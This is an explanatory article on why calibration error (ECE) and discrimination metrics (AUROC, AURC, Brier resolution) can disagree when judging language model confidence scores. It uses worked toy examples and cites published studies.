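# Why discrimination metrics and calibration error disagree about language model confidence

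## Confidence scores and the two ways of judging them

Large language models answer some questions wrongly, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give each answer a *confidence score*, a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. A way of obtaining these scores is called a *confidence method*. With good scores, a company could pass doubtful answers to an employee, and a reader would know when to look something up.

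Confidence scores can mislead too, so they need their own tests. Evaluators test them for *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers at that confidence, usually using the expected calibration error (ECE). They also test for *discrimination*, how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values, usually using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Often one confidence method does better on ECE and a different one does better on AUROC.

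The companies that build the models seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Still, most of the evidence on confidence comes from research papers, which differ in what they measure and how.

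### Scores and labels

ECE and AUROC are both computed from a confidence score and a *correctness label* for each answer. The label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task, it can run tests on the code. Short factual questions are commonly graded by comparing strings. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tidy the text of an answer and count it as correct if it exactly matches an entry on a list of accepted answers. They point out that a valid answer can be marked wrong because it is missing from the list.

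The choice of grading rule can change many correctness labels. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang graded the same answers under two rules. The lenient rule accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or formed part of it, and the strict rule required an exact match. Averaged over fifteen model-dataset pairs, accuracy was 49.3% under the lenient rule and 38.7% under the strict one. About a fifth of the answers counted as correct under the lenient rule were wrong under the strict rule, although the models' confidence in them was unchanged. Grading errors therefore affect any metric that compares confidence with correctness. Essays and other open-ended writing are harder to grade because many different responses may be acceptable, and a score of 1 or 0 may not fit.

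The scores themselves usually come from one of three sources:

- **Token probability.** A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each, so an evaluator can combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens into a score, often by taking their geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long.
- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to write down, next to its answer, the probability that the answer is correct.
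- **Agreement among samples.** The evaluator runs the same question through the model several times and takes as the score the share of runs that end in the most common answer.

Each source has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, covers 27 confidence methods, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement and four use the model's own statement.

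All of these methods can produce numbers between 0 and 1, but there is little reason to assume, without checking, that those numbers are probabilities of being correct. A token probability is the probability of a particular string of text after a particular prompt, so it changes with the prompt. When Kim and Kang computed token scores for a fixed set of answers, the average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Agreement among four samples can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Stated confidence can be nearly as coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B classify the sentences of SST-2, a standard test of whether a film review is positive or negative. The model gave only eight distinct confidence values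 across the whole dataset, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

### Computing ECE and AUROC

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration of calibration: of 100 predictions that each have confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

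Scores at a given level are overconfident if the answers there are right less often than the scores indicate, and underconfident if they are right more often. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was a bad score.

This creates a practical difficulty. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so a test set may hold just one answer with confidence 0.8137, and one answer has no useful rate of correctness. ECE gets round the problem by pooling answers with similar confidence. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, called bins, and sorts the $n$ answers into them. Within each bin $B_m$ the evaluator computes the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap between the two, with each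 bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best value is 0. What goes in is the numerical value of every score, along with the labels and a choice of bins.

Discrimination concerns pairs of answers instead. Take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. If the $n_+$ correct answers have scores $s_i$ and the $n_-$ wrong answers have scores $t_j$, then

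$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to run backwards. AUROC takes in the labels and the order of the scores, and there are no bins to choose. It does need at least one correct and one wrong answer, since otherwise there are no pairs to compare.

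The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers with confidence at or above a threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under this curve equals the probability just defined. Psychologists use the same quantity for human confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, list it among the measures of "metacognitive sensitivity", their field's name for discrimination.

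### Ten answers and two confidence methods

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its *base accuracy*, the share of questions it gets right when it answers all of them, is 0.6. Now suppose we apply two invented confidence methods, Flat and Separating, to these answers. Flat gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. Separating gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.90.

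We compute ECE with ten bins of equal width, following Kim and Kang. Each bin includes its lower edge, and the last one also includes 1. All ten of Flat's scores fall in the bin that starts at 0.6. The average confidence there is 0.60 and 6 of the 10 answers are correct, so the gap is zero and Flat's ECE is 0, the best possible value.

Separating's scores all land in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1. The average confidence in it is

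$$\frac{6 \times 0.99 + 4 \times 0.90}{10} = 0.954,$$

while the share of correct answers is still 0.6. The gap, and so the ECE, is 0.954 − 0.6 = 0.354. ECE estimates depend on the binning: Guo and colleagues put each boundary value in the lower bin, which would move the four wrong answers into a bin of their own and give Separating 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.366.

AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one. Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Under Flat, every pair is a tie and counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the same as random ranking. Under Separating, the correct answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

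| Confidence method | Six correct answers | Four wrong answers | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separating | 0.99 each | 0.90 each | 0.354 | 1 |

On identical answers, Flat has a perfect ECE and Separating a very poor one, yet by AUROC Separating is perfect and Flat is useless. The metrics disagree because ECE depends on the values of the scores and AUROC only on their order. Adding up a method's scores gives an estimate of how many answers are right. Flat's scores add up to 6, which is exactly correct, and Separating's add up to 9.54. But Flat's scores don't show which six answers are right, whereas Separating ranks those six above all the others.

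Both methods are exaggerated, but some real models resemble each of them. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Flat as a degenerate case and reports both metrics together for a fairer evaluation. Stated confidence often varies little, like Flat's, but is poorly calibrated because the repeated value is too high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from each of three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

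Wang and colleagues then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell with the squared difference between the stated confidence and the correctness label. This brought the model closer to Flat. ECE fell during training, so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would have judged the training a success, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted its responses among a few favoured confidence values, which brought its average confidence nearer to its accuracy without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

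Steyvers and Peters reproduce results for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions that show a milder version of Separating. The model's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.778, well above chance, but ran higher than its accuracy. The two metrics can also disagree about which of two ordinary methods is better. Across the twenty pairings of model and dataset that Kim and Kang tested, token probability after a bare question had the better average ECE (0.309 against 0.433 for stated confidence), while stated confidence had the better average AUROC (0.702 against 0.568).

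### Answering only some of the questions

A common use of confidence is *selective prediction*, in which the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or defers to someone else. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system by its coverage and selective risk. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers at a given threshold, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. If the system gives $C$ correct answers and $E$ wrong ones to $N$ questions, coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk is $E/(C+E)$. At a threshold of 0.95, Separating gives only its six correct answers, for a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0. Flat gives all ten answers at any threshold of 0.60 or lower, with a selective risk of 0.4, and none at any higher threshold, which leaves selective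 risk undefined.

Coverage and risk need to be read together, since a system can lower its risk by refusing more questions. Terven and colleagues report a case where both improved. They kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and compared two methods of deciding which to release on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first used the model's own assessment of whether its answer was true, adjusted for calibration. The second used a copy of the model they had trained to recognise correct answers. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage rose from 20.2% with the first method to 30.9% with the second, and the error rate among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. More often, changing the threshold or method raises coverage and risk together, so many evaluators prefer to summarise the whole range of thresholds by the area under a curve of selective risk against coverage.

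## Why ECE and AUROC can disagree on the same answers

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, though it can change ECE. Every term in the AUROC sum keeps its value because $g(s_i) > g(t_j)$ exactly when $s_i > t_j$, and ties stay ties.

The invented method Separating gives correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.90, so its AUROC is 1. Rescaling these scores can change the ECE without changing the AUROC, as long as correct answers still score higher than wrong ones. Halving the scores lowers the average confidence to 0.477 and the ECE from 0.354 to 0.123. Dividing the original scores by 100 instead raises the ECE to 0.590. Applying the function $g(s) = (s - 0.90)/0.09$ to the original scores turns 0.90 into 0 and 0.99 into 1, which lowers the ECE to 0.

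### Calibrated scores that rank poorly

Flat, which gives all ten answers 0.60, is perfectly calibrated and does not rank them at all. Calibrated scores can also rank answers moderately well. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.5, and both values are perfectly calibrated. At 0.9 there are 45 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and at 0.5 there are 25 of each. The 70 correct and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the scores tie in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850, so

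$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1125 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 850}{2100} = 0.738.$$

ECE is already 0, so recalibration cannot lower it. AUROC is still well below 1, mainly because half of the answers have the same score, and only half of those are correct.

If a model is perfectly calibrated, accuracy at every confidence level equals the confidence, so higher-scored answers are right more often and AUROC cannot fall below 0.5. But ECE can be 0 without perfect calibration, because it only compares average confidence with accuracy within each bin. Suppose eleven of twenty answers are right, each with a confidence of 0.541, and the other nine are wrong, each with a confidence of 0.561. All twenty fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.55, so ECE is 0. AUROC is also 0, because every wrong answer has a higher confidence than every right one.

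### Splitting the Brier score

The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ of an answer and its correctness label $y_i$:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct.

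In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three terms. To apply his decomposition, we put answers with the same score into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the base accuracy is $a$. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

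*Reliability*, like ECE, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it squares the gap. Despite the name, a lower value is better. *Resolution* measures how much accuracy varies across groups. A higher value is better, so it is subtracted from the total. *Uncertainty* depends only on base accuracy, so it is the same for every confidence method applied to the same answers.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the derivation in two steps. Within a group, the average squared difference between confidence and label equals the squared gap $(c_k - a_k)^2$ plus the variance of the labels, $a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaged over the groups, that variance equals the variance of all the labels, $a(1-a)$, minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group accuracies.

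All of Flat's answers form one group with confidence and accuracy at 0.6, so its reliability and resolution are both 0. Separating's answers form two groups, six correct answers at confidence 0.99 and four wrong answers at 0.90. Its reliability is 0.6 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.324, nearly all of it from the wrong answers. Its resolution is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.240.

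| Scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Separating | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Separating, ideally recalibrated | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |

Flat has a better total Brier score than Separating. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability, because it then scores better than always stating the base rate, which is what Flat does. Separating fails that test as it stands.

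The table's last row follows from an interpretation of Murphy's terms that Siegert proposed in 2017 and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes. It replaces each score with the actual accuracy of its group. Reliability is how much this lowers the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the new Brier score is than that of a constant forecast of the base accuracy. For Separating, the replacement changes 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, and the Brier score drops from 0.324 to 0. For Flat, the score of 0.60 already equals the accuracy, so the Brier score doesn't change. Recalibration can therefore remove all of Separating's error but none of Flat's.

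Resolution and AUROC can differ sharply because resolution doesn't depend on whether the higher scores go to right or wrong answers. If Separating gave its wrong answers 0.99 and its right answers 0.90, its resolution would still be 0.240, but its AUROC would be 0. Resolution is also hard to use with finely graded scores such as token probabilities. If no two answers share a score, every group has one member and an accuracy of 0 or 1, so resolution reaches its maximum whatever the scores are. Evaluators therefore have to pool answers. They usually bin them, but Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, also state the identity for a fitted increasing curve, which needs no bins.

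### What recalibration does to the ranking

Recalibration maps scores to new values using a rule fitted on held-out answers with known labels. Whether AUROC changes depends on the shape of the rule.

*Platt scaling* replaces each answer's final score $c$ with $\sigma(\alpha \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers. When $\alpha$ is positive, the new score strictly increases with the old one, so AUROC stays the same. *Temperature scaling* of a single score is the special case with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. It also keeps the ranking, but it can correct less miscalibration. Scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5 at any temperature, so the four wrong answers that Separating scores at 0.90 would each still have a squared error of more than 0.25, and the Brier score could not fall below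 0.10. Platt scaling can bring the Brier score as close to 0 as we like because it can also adjust $\beta$.

*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Where higher-scored answers are less accurate than lower-scored ones, it gives them all the same value, creating ties. Suppose four held-out answers have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and are wrong, right, wrong and right. Isotonic regression assigns them 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. AUROC on these four answers rises from 0.75 to 0.875 because a pair in the wrong order is now tied. The same tie may lower AUROC on new answers if those scored 0.6 are generally more accurate than those scored 0.4.

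Recalibration often has only a small net effect on discrimination. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025) applied isotonic regression to the confidence scores of a language model system for photonics research. ECE fell from 0.325 to 0.164, while the area under the risk-coverage curve fell only from 0.079 to 0.076. With just sixty questions, the second change could easily be noise.

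Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why selective prediction gains so little from recalibration. They study the *selective classification gap*. At a given coverage, this is the accuracy that a perfect ranking would achieve on the answered questions, minus the accuracy that the actual ranking achieves. A strictly increasing map picks out the same answers at the same coverage, so the gap cannot change. (A fixed threshold is another matter. After recalibration, a threshold of 0.8 may let through quite a different set of answers, simply because it now corresponds to a different coverage.)

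Temperature scaling in a classifier with three or more classes is a partial exception. The temperature divides the raw scores of all the classes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the confidence is the largest of these. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the first input's confidence from 0.576 to 0.411 and the second's from 0.512 to 0.428, which reverses their order. In the first input, two classes score moderately below the top class, and both gain a lot of probability at the higher temperature. In the second, one class scores close to the top class and the other far below it. They argue that such swaps are rare because they need unusual combinations of raw scores, though they cite other work in which temperature scaling slightly improved selective prediction.

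Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, agree with this. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, gives the following figures, where the gap is averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Network | Confidence method | ECE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Largest class probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
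| | The same, temperature-scaled | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| | Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Largest class probability | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| | The same, temperature-scaled | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| | Ensemble of five networks | 0.026 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, had a slightly worse ECE than temperature scaling but a much smaller gap. Averaging changes some predictions as well as their confidence, so better ranking may not explain the whole improvement. Rabanser and Papernot report the same pattern for the language model Gemma 3 4B on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies.

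A recalibration method that can reorder answers may also make their ranking worse. The thesis lists binning methods and *vector scaling*, which adjusts each class separately, among the ways to improve a ranking. But the paper advises against histogram binning and vector scaling, citing later evidence that both consistently lower AUROC in selective classification.

### Scaling the tokens before combining them

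With language models, the effect of scaling depends on when it happens. Many confidence methods combine the probabilities of several tokens into one score, and applying a temperature to each token can change the order of those scores, even if the answers stay fixed.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at each step, and answer A has token probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, while answer B has 0.70 and 0.66. Their geometric means are 0.671 and 0.680, so B ranks higher. At temperature 2, A's probabilities become 0.75 and 0.5, and B's become 0.604 and 0.582. The geometric means are now 0.612 and 0.593, so A ranks higher. Applying an increasing function to the original geometric means could not have reversed the ranking.

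Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested this kind of scaling on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question they sampled ten responses, used a separate model to group those with the same meaning, computed a confidence for each group, and took the answer from the group with the highest confidence. They fitted one temperature for each pair of model and dataset, and measured calibration with a variant of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers.

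For Qwen-2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using the fitted temperature instead of the default of 1 reduced calibration error from 0.473 to 0.084 and raised AUROC from 0.687 to 0.799. The confidence measure in that test adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the responses in a group. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage that the model has just read, calibration error under a different measure rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.055, while AUROC rose from 0.537, barely above chance, to 0.743. Scaling a finished score could not have produced either AUROC gain.

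However, these figures do not isolate the effect on ranking, because temperature also changes which responses the model samples, and so which group wins and whether the final answer is right. The scores before and after fitting therefore belong to partly different answers. AUROC also did not always improve. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with the measure that did so well on SQuAD, calibration error fell from 0.135 at the fixed temperature of 0.5 used in earlier work to 0.036 at the fitted temperature, but AUROC also fell, from 0.739 to 0.709.

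### Calibration methods that change the training

The same conflict appeared earlier in image classifiers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, asked whether better-calibrated confidence is also better for detecting a network's mistakes. They looked mainly at training techniques that other researchers had recommended for calibration. *Mixup* trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, *label smoothing* lowers the target for the true class slightly below 100%, and *focal loss* gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high confidence.

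On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, a standard network, ResNet110, had an AUROC of 0.908 with ordinary training. Mixup lowered it to 0.869 and label smoothing to 0.819, while focal loss left it almost unchanged at 0.907. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829. Zhu and colleagues explain that these techniques often reduce overconfidence by merely matching average confidence to accuracy, which can push the scores of right and wrong answers closer together.

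AUROC's invariance does not apply here, because training with a different objective produces a different network, with different predictions and a different ranking. The damage also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of wrong predictions that are accepted when the confidence threshold is low enough to keep 95% of the correct ones. Mixup lowered that share from 45.0% to 41.2%, so an evaluator who saw only this figure would have seen an improvement, if anything.

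A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extended the finding to many methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) objected that, with the right techniques, calibration can help detect failures in certain tasks. The papers disagree less than they seem to, since a calibration technique that changes the ranking may improve or worsen it.

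### Repairing calibration and repairing ranking

Poor calibration and poor discrimination need different fixes, which matters when choosing between two confidence methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) notes that recalibration after training can often improve calibration, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the architecture or the training. Flat illustrates why, because any rule that uses only the score must give all ten of Flat's answers the same new value. Separating them requires other information, such as further samples, a second model or the network's internal activity.

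Sometimes the model already contains that information. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, they found signs that it could improve substantially on the classifier's own confidence, with or without temperature scaling. It could add little to the ensemble.

Recalibration needs labelled answers that resemble the ones the scores will be used on. Lamb and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions each time, and they cite earlier evidence that language models need recalibrating in a new domain. If the model with calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.5 moves to harder questions, where those answers are right only 70% and 30% of the time, ECE rises from 0 to 0.2, while AUROC falls only from 0.738 to 0.70.

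The ranking remained valid in that example only because both groups lost the same amount of accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective classification gap widened as they corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images more severely. They also examined a cancer-detection task in which the test slides came from a different hospital. Someone could use new labels from that hospital to refit the confidence values, but an increasing map fitted to those labels would leave the answers in the same order.

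## Drawing a risk-coverage curve and reading its area

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among answered questions changes as the system answers more of them. Like AUROC, it depends only on correctness labels and the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing recalibration leaves it unchanged. But AUROC compares pairs of answers, while the risk-coverage curve is built by adding answers in order from the highest score to the lowest.

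### From a ranked list to an area

To draw the curve for $n$ answers, an evaluator takes four steps:

1. Sort the answers from highest confidence to lowest.
2. For every $k$ from 1 to $n$, divide the number of errors among the top $k$ answers by $k$. This is the selective risk $R_k$ of a system that gives only those $k$ answers.
3. Plot $R_k$ against the coverage, $k/n$.
4. Average the $n$ values of $R_k$.

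The average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

It is an area because each $R_k$ is the height of a bar with width $1/n$. Lower values are better.

Separating, the invented method that gives right answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.90, puts its six correct answers first. Its selective risk is 0 up to a coverage of 0.6 and then rises with each of the four errors:

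$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{7} + \frac{2}{8} + \frac{3}{9} + \frac{4}{10}\right) = 0.113$$

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the general form of this sum for a perfect ranking. No method can score below 0.113 on these ten answers, because even a ranking that puts every error last must include them by full coverage.

Flat gives every answer 0.60, so its scores don't rank the answers. If the system picks $k$ of the ten answers at random, an average of 40% of them will be wrong, whatever $k$ is, so Flat's AURC is 0.400. Random scores also give an average AURC of 0.400 on these answers. In general, a method whose scores are unrelated to correctness has an expected AURC equal to the model's overall error rate.

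AURC gives equal weight to every level of coverage, but a system in use has one threshold and so one coverage. It is worth looking at the curve itself, as an experiment by Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, illustrates. Gogulapati trained an image classifier that got 7.08% of 10,000 test images wrong, and then compared several ways of scoring its confidence. One was the largest class probability. Another combined that probability with two other signals: how widely the classifier spread its probability over the classes, and how far the image's internal features lay from those typical of the predicted class. Some points on the two curves are:

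| Largest class probability: coverage | Selective risk | Combined score: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.8% | 0.65% | 67.7% | 1.52% |
| 80.4% | 1.28% | 80.6% | 2.21% |
| 88.6% | 2.75% | 88.3% | 2.98% |
| 93.7% | 4.36% | 93.8% | 4.36% |
| 100% | 7.08% | 100% | 7.08% |

The combined score had the lower AUROC, 0.881 against 0.923. The two scores had the same risk at 94% coverage, but at 80% coverage the combined score left about 70% more errors among the accepted answers. The results come from a single training run, so the small gap at 88% coverage may be due to chance.

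### Tied scores

The procedure above doesn't cover the case where several answers have the same score. Ties are common with stated confidence, which often takes only a few distinct values. Some definitions of AURC, such as the one in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), assume that there are no ties.

If the evaluator's code leaves tied answers in their existing order, the AURC depends partly on that order. Flat's AURC could range from 0.113, if the six correct answers come first, to 0.738, if the four wrong ones do, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 over random orders. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found this fault in an earlier public implementation, which treated every answer as its own threshold even when scores were equal. They note that the noise is worst when many scores cluster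 at 0 or 1.

A simple remedy is to use the expected risk over all orders of the tied answers. Suppose $t$ answers, $a$ of them wrong, rank above a tied group of $g$ answers, $b$ of them wrong. After the system has given $j$ answers from the group, the expected risk is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+j}] = \frac{a + j\,b/g}{t + j}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, g.$$

Gogulapati uses this formula. For Flat, $t$ and $a$ are 0, $g$ is 10 and $b$ is 4, so the expected risk is 0.4 at every $k$. The rule is also consistent with AUROC, which counts a tied pair as half because a random order would be correct half the time.

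Other evaluators compute a point only at each distinct score and then join the points. Jaeger and colleagues join them with straight lines. Another option is a step, in which every coverage within a tied group gets the risk of answering the whole group. The definition of AURC in Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, amounts to this when there are ties. The choice matters even for ten answers:

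| How the evaluator fills the gaps | Flat | Separating |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk within each tied group | 0.400 | 0.113 |
| Straight lines, with the curve level down to zero coverage | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| Straight lines, with risk 0 at zero coverage | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| Steps | 0.400 | 0.160 |

The area also depends on how the left end of the curve is drawn. No threshold keeps only some of Flat's ten answers, so its only real point is a risk of 0.4 at full coverage. A straight line from there to zero risk at zero coverage gives an area of 0.200, half of what random scores would get on average, although Flat is no more useful than they are. Jaeger and colleagues describe a related fault in another implementation, where the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage the method could reach. This favours methods whose most confident group is large. Their own code holds the risk constant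 from that lowest coverage down to zero.

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how much such choices can affect a comparison of language model confidence methods. They used the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy instead of risk against the share of questions rejected instead of the share answered, so higher is better. By convention, it ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. On Qwen3-32B, agreement among four samples had the best area of five methods when straight lines connected the points (0.808) and the worst when steps did (0.683). Token probability, which seldom produces ties, stayed at 0.723. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where token probability was unavailable, switching from straight lines to steps moved agreement from first to last of four methods. They found that the public code of several earlier studies used straight lines.

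They argue for steps, because a threshold must accept or reject a whole tied group. On SST-2, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence gave 97.9% accuracy with 23.6% of answers rejected, and the next available threshold gave 98.7% with 39.7% rejected. They also object to breaking ties at random, which in their view still makes methods with few distinct scores look better than they are. I think whether random tie-breaking is appropriate depends on the system. A system that sends a random half of a tied group to an employee gets the expected risk, but one that can only move a threshold doesn't, so steps describe it more accurately.

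Conventions for computing the area can differ even when no confidence scores are tied. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) connects the points with straight lines from a coverage of $1/n$ to 1 and divides the area under them by the width of that range. With one point per answer, this would give Separating an AURC of 0.103 instead of 0.113. AURC values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention.

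### How much each error counts

An error near the top of the ranking raises AURC much more than one near the bottom, because it stays among the answered questions at almost every coverage. The exact amount follows from reordering the sum. Let $e_j$ be 1 if the answer at rank $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. That answer belongs to the top $k$ whenever $k \ge j$, and if it is wrong, it adds $1/k$ to $R_k$. So

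$$\text{AURC} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

*UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives errors different costs, includes this derivation. With ten answers, the weights are:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an error | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

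The weights add up to 1, apart from rounding. Separating's errors are at ranks 7 to 10, so its AURC is the sum of the last four weights, 0.113. A single error at rank 1 contributes 0.293, more than twice as much as those four errors together.

The formula also helps check whether a reported difference is large enough to matter. Moving an error from rank $j$ to rank $j+1$ lowers AURC by $1/(nj)$. In the sixty-question photonics study by Bhavsar and colleagues, recalibration lowered AURC by only 0.003. Moving one error from rank 5 to rank 6 would lower it by 1/300, or 0.0033, which is about the same amount. An error at rank 1 would alone contribute 0.078, about as much as the whole reported AURC, so one mistake in grading a very confident answer could double the reported value.

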